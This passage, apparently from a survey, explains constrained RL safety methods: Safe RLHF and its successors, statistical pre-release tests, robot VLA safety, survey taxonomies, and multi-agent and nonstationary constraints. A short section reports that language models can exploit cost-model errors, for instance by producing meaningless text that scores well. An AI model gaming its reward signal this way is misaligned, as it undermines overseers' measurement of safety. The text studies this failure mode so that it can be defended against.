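3. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers tend to score above 0 and harmless ones below.
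4. The language model learns, by the Lagrangian method, to increase its average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

The parts correspond to those of a constrained Markov decision process as follows.

| Constrained decision process | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of one) |
| Reward | The reward model's score for the finished answer |
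| Cost | The cost model's score for the finished answer |
| Threshold | The highest acceptable average cost score |

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, through three rounds of this process. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of test answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original.

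Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69 percent of helpfulness judgements and 67 percent of safety judgements when they ranked the two separately, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference. The adaptive multiplier did better than seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low penalties improved one goal at the expense of the other, and penalties of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. The comparison covered only seven values, so a better fixed penalty may exist.

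### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. But in Safe RLHF, harmless answers have negative costs, which can cancel out the positive costs of harmful ones.

When a limit applies to average cost, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. If every harmless answer scored −10 and every harmful one 5, up to two thirds of answers could be harmful and the average would still meet the limit.

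Their method, RePO, counts negative costs as zero, so a safe answer to one prompt can't make up for a harmful answer to another. When they applied it to Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 96 percent of answers safe, compared with 91 percent for Safe RLHF. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, rated 72 percent safe, compared with 51 percent for Safe RLHF. The two models rated answers to partly different prompts, so the gap between their ratings is not all due to errors in the cost model. But RePO did not make every answer safe, which was its goal.

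*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the original model. Its method, RAD, lines up the two models' costs from lowest to highest and adds up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower. This total must reach a chosen minimum, set to 10 in the experiments. Gaps where the new model's cost is higher don't count against it. If every answer from the original model has a cost of 0, and the new model's answers are split evenly between costs of −30 and 30, the total is 15. The new model passes, although half of its answers have become much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the gaps where the new model's cost is higher to vanish, and report that these usually shrink towards zero during training.

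A designer can also give more weight to the highest costs. With weights based on CVaR, the cost model rated 97 percent of answers safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 92 percent with equal weights. On unfamiliar prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version above Safe RLHF 29 percent of the time and below it 25 percent. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

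### Testing a model before release

An earlier method, HC-RLHF, adds a statistical test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside during training. The finished model answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m.

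Here m is the number of answers and t depends on how much confidence the designer wants. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. Training uses a stricter limit than the real one so that the model is more likely to pass.

The researchers allowed a 10 percent chance of returning a model whose average cost was too high, and this never happened in 30 trials. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 percent, so it only just supports the claim that the rate stays within the 10 percent limit.

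Even if the test measured the average perfectly, a model could pass it and still give many harmful answers. Suppose 4,000 answers have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound on the average at 90 percent confidence is about −0.8, so the model passes a limit of 0. But if the costs follow a normal distribution, 46 percent of the answers are harmful. The guarantee also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

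Other successors try to simplify constrained training or make it use fewer resources. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for the large amount of memory and computation it needs to train three models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

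### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits apply to the cost model's scores, which are only estimates of harm. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models gave the wrong label, safe or unsafe, to about 15 percent of test answers. If the cost model rates a harmful answer as safe, the language model is not penalised for it and may learn to write more answers like it.

A language model can also learn to exploit errors in the scores. Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully, partly to stop their model from writing meaningless text that scored well. Safe RLHF and its successors penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits such exploitation but does not correct the cost model's errors. The ratings by people and independent models are therefore better evidence of safety than the share of answers the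 cost model approves.

### Models that see and act

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Ji and colleagues report that constrained training improved safety by 34.2 percent and helpfulness by 34.3 percent. They also used a separate guard model to filter a model's answers and have the original model rewrite them, which improved safety by 40.9 percent after five rounds.

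*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes it, the method defines safety conditions, provokes unsafe behaviour and builds costs from the conditions. It therefore doesn't learn its costs from people's comparisons. According to a summary of *SafeVLA*, the method reduced the cost of safety violations by 83.58 percent and slightly improved task performance.

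*VLSA* (2025) objects that such training treats safety as a soft goal, because nothing enforces the limits once the robot is running. It proposes a separate layer that enforces explicit safety constraints without further training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the training, but the robot pursues reward while a learned critic judges its situation safe and focuses on recovery when it gets close to danger. The critic learns from safety scores that another AI model assigns to images, which removes the need to label costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced the total safety cost by 57 percent on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

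### Exploring with text and exploring with actions

Safe RLHF does not try to keep the language model safe while it learns. The model has to write harmful answers so that the cost model can penalise them, and the researchers searched for prompts that would produce more. This is acceptable because the answers go only to other programs and to crowdworkers. Reading the answers still does some harm, and Dai and colleagues held regular meetings to help the crowdworkers cope with the stress.

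An agent that sends emails, changes files or moves a robot arm can do damage before anyone has scored the action. If it deletes the only copy of a patient's records, scoring the deletion as harmful afterwards won't restore them. Safe RLHF was also designed for single answers, but harm from an agent may build up over many steps that each look acceptable.

An agent can still learn from mistakes if it makes them in a model of the world. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies on the costs that a video model predicts for their future actions. Like any simulator, the video model may miss some dangers. For an agent on a live system, a learned cost function can help define harm, but the agent also needs a safe starting policy or a safety filter.

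## How do later surveys classify the field?

In 2015, García and Fernández sorted methods by whether the designer changes the criterion or the exploration process. Most of the algorithms in use now are newer. Later surveys sort methods by other features, such as what a limit applies to, how strong a guarantee is, or whether the agent is safe while it learns. One method can therefore appear under several headings.

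### What the limit applies to

*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) covers methods that learn without a model of the environment. It divides constraints into cumulative ones, which limit a total or an average over time, and instantaneous ones, which apply at every step. An instantaneous constraint is explicit if the agent can check it with a formula before acting, and implicit if the agent has to learn which actions break it. For the hospital robot, a limit on its speed is explicit, while a limit on skidding is implicit.

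Wachi, Shen and Sui divide the same field more finely, into seven formulations. A 2023 survey, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, focuses on constraints that apply in every state.

The distinction between explicit and implicit constraints helps show when training can be safe. The robot can obey its speed limit, an explicit constraint, from the first step, but it has to learn what makes it skid, which is implicit. Liu and colleagues conclude that model-free agents inevitably break constraints, and that only a human ready to intervene can prevent every unsafe action. But a safe starting policy or a trusted model can also prevent accidents, since each is a source of outside knowledge, as a human supervisor is.

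*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) covers reinforcement learning and any other search in which testing a bad option does irreversible harm, such as a series of laboratory experiments that could wreck the equipment. It separates safety constraints from feasibility constraints, which an option can break without serious consequences. For example, a drug that does nothing breaks a feasibility constraint, while one that poisons the patient breaks a safety constraint.

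They also give the search a budget of failures, and the search must stop once the budget is used up. The budget is often zero, but it can be larger if a failure only crashes an expensive simulation. The usual threshold on expected cost instead resets every episode, so a robot with a limit of 0.01 expected contacts per trip can make about 100 contacts in 10,000 trips. With a budget of five failures, the hospital would have to end training after five contacts.

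### How strong the guarantee is

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, bring together work from control theory and reinforcement learning. They define three levels of safety:

- At Level III, the system satisfies its constraints at every step with certainty.
- At Level II, it satisfies each constraint at each step with at least a chosen probability.
- At Level I, the method only encourages the system to satisfy its constraints.

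Level I, the lowest level, includes both penalties and limits on expected total cost. An agent that solves a CMDP perfectly therefore reaches only this level, because its constraint does not limit the cost of any particular step.

However, the levels are a poor guide to how often a system violates its constraint, because the numbers the designer chooses can matter more. A Level II system that satisfies its constraint with 99 percent probability at each of 100 independent steps has a 63 percent chance of violating it at least once. A Level I system limited to 0.01 expected violations per episode has at most a 1 percent chance of any violation in an episode.

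Brunke and colleagues sort methods by how they use a model of the robot's movement. Some start with an approximate model and learn the uncertain part, some encourage safety in ordinary reinforcement learning, and some certify a learned controller, for instance with a safety filter. Krasowski and colleagues survey part of this last group, filters with hard guarantees, in more detail.

### When the agent is safe

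Wang, Wang and Cheng (2023), in the Chinese-language survey *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, follow García and Fernández in requiring safety during learning or in later use, but not necessarily both. Kushwaha and colleagues require both, as does Tomashevskiy (2026) in the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*. By this stricter definition, an ordinary Lagrangian method isn't safe reinforcement learning. Kushwaha and colleagues still cover such methods at length, and they list training without any violations as an open problem.

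Wang and colleagues are the most explicit about whether each approach is safe in training and in use. They keep García and Fernández's two branches and add offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data. They mark Lagrangian methods as unsafe in training and safe in use, and offline learning as the reverse. An offline agent can't hurt anyone during training because it doesn't act, but its final policy may lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

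Some of the marks are too generous. Trust-region methods such as CPO count as safe in training, although CPO broke its constraint in nearly all of the 2019 Safety Gym environments. Human supervision counts as safe at both times, but Wang and colleagues themselves report that one such method could handle only simple accidents, could not rule out dangerous actions, and might need more than a year of supervision in a complex environment. That method trains a program to imitate the human's interventions and then take over, so the protection depends on how well the program imitates the human.

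### Questions and techniques

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) organise *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* around five questions, which they call "2H3W" for two hows and three whats: how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, what applications exist, what benchmarks can test the methods, and what challenges remain. One algorithm can be relevant to all five, so the questions don't separate the methods into groups. Gu and colleagues sort the methods mainly by whether the agent uses a model of its environment.

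The survey examines how much experience an algorithm needs before its cost settles below the limit. According to the survey, earlier ones had not analyzed this question thoroughly. But the question treats early violations as an accepted part of learning, and two algorithms that need the same amount of data can do very different amounts of harm.

Kushwaha and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods into four groups: constrained optimisation, safety shields, risk-sensitive methods and multi-agent methods. The first three groups are defined by technique and the fourth by the number of agents, so a multi-agent version of CPO fits both the first and the fourth.

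| Survey | Scope | Sorts methods by | Safety during training | Missing from the classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Learning and optimisation in which tests can do harm | Aim, technique and type of problem | A budget of failures, often zero | Limits on variance |
| Liu and colleagues | Model-free learning | Whether limits apply to totals or to every step | Expects violations unless a human intervenes | Model-based methods |
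| Brunke and colleagues | Robot control | Use of a model of the robot's movement | Part of the basic problem | Multi-agent systems |
| Gu and colleagues | Methods, theory and applications | Use of a model | Counts the data needed to meet the limit | Changing environments |
| Wang and colleagues | Methods, benchmarks and applications | What the designer changes, plus offline learning | Marks each approach as safe or unsafe | Multi-agent systems |
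| Kushwaha and colleagues | CMDPs with one or more agents | Technique and number of agents | Required by definition, but unsolved | Offline learning |
| Tomashevskiy | Changing environments | How the agent adapts | Required for the agent's whole lifetime | Multi-agent systems |

### Works that change places

A paper usually poses a problem and offers an algorithm for it, and surveys differ in which of the two they classify. García and Fernández's 2015 survey puts Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 paper under risk-sensitive criteria. But when Kushwaha and colleagues describe that survey's categories, they cite the paper as the example of the constrained criterion. They may have meant Geibel's 2006 paper, which the survey does put under the constrained criterion.

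Either label suits Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 paper. They wanted a good policy whose probability of reaching an error state stays below a threshold, which is a constrained problem. Their algorithm combines return and risk in a weighted objective and adjusts the weight until the policy meets the threshold. García and Fernández classified the paper by its weighted objective, whereas Kushwaha and colleagues cite it for the limit on the probability of failure.

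The classification of Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return has changed more between surveys. García and Fernández treat it as a constraint. Kim and colleagues also place it under the constrained criterion, but separate it from ordinary safety constraints because it concerns routes between safe states. Gu and colleagues list it as one of five definitions of safety.

Wachi, Shen and Sui's seven formulations do not include the requirement that the agent be able to get home if someone recalls it. Their formulations limit the costs or unsafe states that the agent actually meets, whereas this requirement concerns what the agent could do. A designer could make it fit the seven by labelling a state unsafe whenever the chance of getting home from there is too low, but would first have to work out those chances, which is most of the difficulty.

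Surveys also disagree about how well the same method works. Kushwaha and colleagues write that Dalal's safety layer, which corrects each action with a learned model, guaranteed zero violations during training on the tasks in its paper. Liu and colleagues give it their lowest mark for theoretical support. Wang and colleagues object that it adjusts only one step at a time, so it can't ensure safety over a whole episode. The critics have the better case, because a method can avoid violations in tests without guaranteeing safety.

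Some classifications are wrong. Wang and colleagues put Sauté RL among the Lagrangian methods, but it has no multiplier. It adds the remaining budget to the state, and Liu and colleagues list an earlier method of this kind under a separate heading, state augmentation.

### Constraints on several agents

Suppose the hospital buys a second robot, and the main corridor is wide enough for only one. Each robot takes the corridor on 30 percent of trips, independently of the other, and the cost is 1 whenever both are there. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If one robot starts taking the corridor on 60 percent of trips, the expected cost doubles to 0.18, even though the other robot behaves as before.

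The usual model is a constrained Markov game. Each agent chooses its own action and may have its own reward, costs and thresholds, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. Kushwaha and colleagues let each agent's cost depend on everyone's actions, while in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) it depends only on the state and the agent's own action. The simpler version can still assign a cost when two robots block a corridor, but only one step later, when the state shows both robots there.

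A designer could treat the whole team as one agent and use an ordinary constrained method, but ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. MACPO, a multi-agent version of CPO, instead updates the agents one after another. This matters because changes that each meet a limit separately can exceed it together. Suppose the expected cost is the product of two robots' shares of corridor trips, and the limit is 0.12. If both shares are 30 percent, each robot calculates that it can raise its own to 40 percent, since 0.4 × 0.3 is 0.12. If both do so at once, the cost is 0.16. If one goes first, the other can take that change into account and stay at 30 percent.

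Kushwaha and colleagues report a theorem that with this procedure, the team's reward never falls and every constraint holds after every update. The theorem requires tiny updates because its bound on the change in cost multiplies the KL divergence between old and new policies by 4γ/(1 − γ)² and by the largest cost advantage. With γ at 0.99 and an advantage of 1, the divergence is multiplied by about 40,000. To guarantee that an update uses no more than 1 unit of slack, the agents' combined divergence must stay below about 0.000025, which is 1/400 of what the trust region allowed in the earlier CPO example.

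A reward that never falls can also stop rising before it reaches the highest possible value. When the robots use the corridor on 40 and 30 percent of trips, neither can use it more without breaking the limit. If one used it on every trip and the other on 12 percent, the expected cost would still be 0.12, but with rewards of 10 for the corridor and 4 for the passage, their combined reward would rise from 12.2 to 14.7. If the robots changed their behavior one at a time, one would first have to give up some of its reward to get there.

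If the robots belonged to rival companies, both might refuse to give way. The natural solution is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its own reward without breaking a constraint, given what the others do. Shares of 40 and 30 percent are an equilibrium, but so are 100 and 12, and 12 and 100, so the safety limit doesn't determine which robot gives way. Kushwaha and colleagues say that algorithms for finding such equilibria are not well developed.

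Agents may also be unable to see one another. In one method that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, each agent considers only neighbours within a few links of it in a communication network. Another approach splits the shared cost into one cost per agent, which works only if each harm has a single source. A designer could instead set each robot's cost to the harm that its absence would have prevented, but this would count the harm in the corridor example twice. The absence of either robot would have kept the corridor clear, so each would be assigned a cost of 1.

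### Constraints in a changing environment

An environment is nonstationary if its rewards, costs or transition probabilities change over time. Tomashevskiy argues that earlier surveys assume this doesn't happen. In the two-route example, suppose building work doubles the number of patients along the fast route, so each trip on it has a cost of 2. The robot's policy of taking the fast route on 30 percent of trips now has an expected cost of 0.6 per trip, twice the limit. If the robot takes 20 trips to adjust, its expected cost over those trips exceeds the limit by a total of 6.

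Sometimes the limit has to change. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a self-driving car that learned with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, which may be dangerously slow on a highway and much too fast off the road. The survey calls a constraint predefined if neither its cost function nor its threshold can change, partially adjustable if one can, and adjustable if both can.

The survey sorts methods by how the agent copes with change:

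- Passive methods keep the agent in situations that still resemble its training. This fails if the change affects everything, even gradually.
- Reactive methods update the policy as new data arrive. One of them restarts its learning periodically so that outdated experience does less damage.
- Quick methods use recent data to infer a hidden context, such as the weather, and pick a policy to suit it.
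- Proactive methods predict the next context before it arrives.

The boundaries are not sharp. Tomashevskiy lists a shielding method by Steven Carr and colleagues as reactive in one table and quick in another.

Only that method and one proactive method offer hard guarantees. Both require the designer to specify in advance what the agent must avoid, which is difficult when future conditions are unknown. Most of the other methods assume that the environment changes smoothly, so they could fail if it changes suddenly.

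Tomashevskiy knew of no work that treated the speed of adjustment as a safety constraint. In the two-route example, requiring the agent to adjust within five trips would cut the total excess from 6 to 1.5. A few months later, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) proposed a system with limits on adaptation speed and with safety requirements that change with the inferred context. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a total budget into limits for individual states while the agent runs, because the same action can be riskier in one context than in another. Little shared evidence exists so far on how well such methods work. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) calls the combination of safety and continual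 learning comparatively unexplored and introduces three test environments for it.

### Has the constrained criterion become the default?

Kushwaha and colleagues call the CMDP the "prevalent formalism" for safe reinforcement learning. Their survey and the one by Liu and colleagues both chose CMDPs as their subject, so they can't show how common the formalism is elsewhere.

Works with a broader subject provide better evidence. Gu and colleagues say researchers often model safe reinforcement learning as a CMDP, and Wang and colleagues say researchers usually do. Tomashevskiy, who focuses mainly on change, also starts from a limit on expected cost. The safe-learning chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces CMDPs before shields and barrier functions.

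But these authors do not all mean the same thing by a CMDP. Wang and colleagues use the term for problems with either a limit at every step or a limit on expected total cost. They say that the limit at every step usually requires a model, and that the expected-cost version is more widely used without one. A cost function separate from the reward, with a threshold, has become standard across most of the field, but the limit on expected cost is the default mainly in model-free learning.

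Robotics has a different tradition, and Brunke and colleagues describe safety there mainly in terms of permitted states, permitted commands and stable movement. Expected cost appears only in their weakest level of safety. In the searches that Kim and colleagues survey, the aim is to avoid testing any unsafe option, so a good average is not enough.

Expected cost is probably popular largely because it suits the algorithms that researchers already have. The most widely used benchmarks also measure average cost, which favours methods that limit it.
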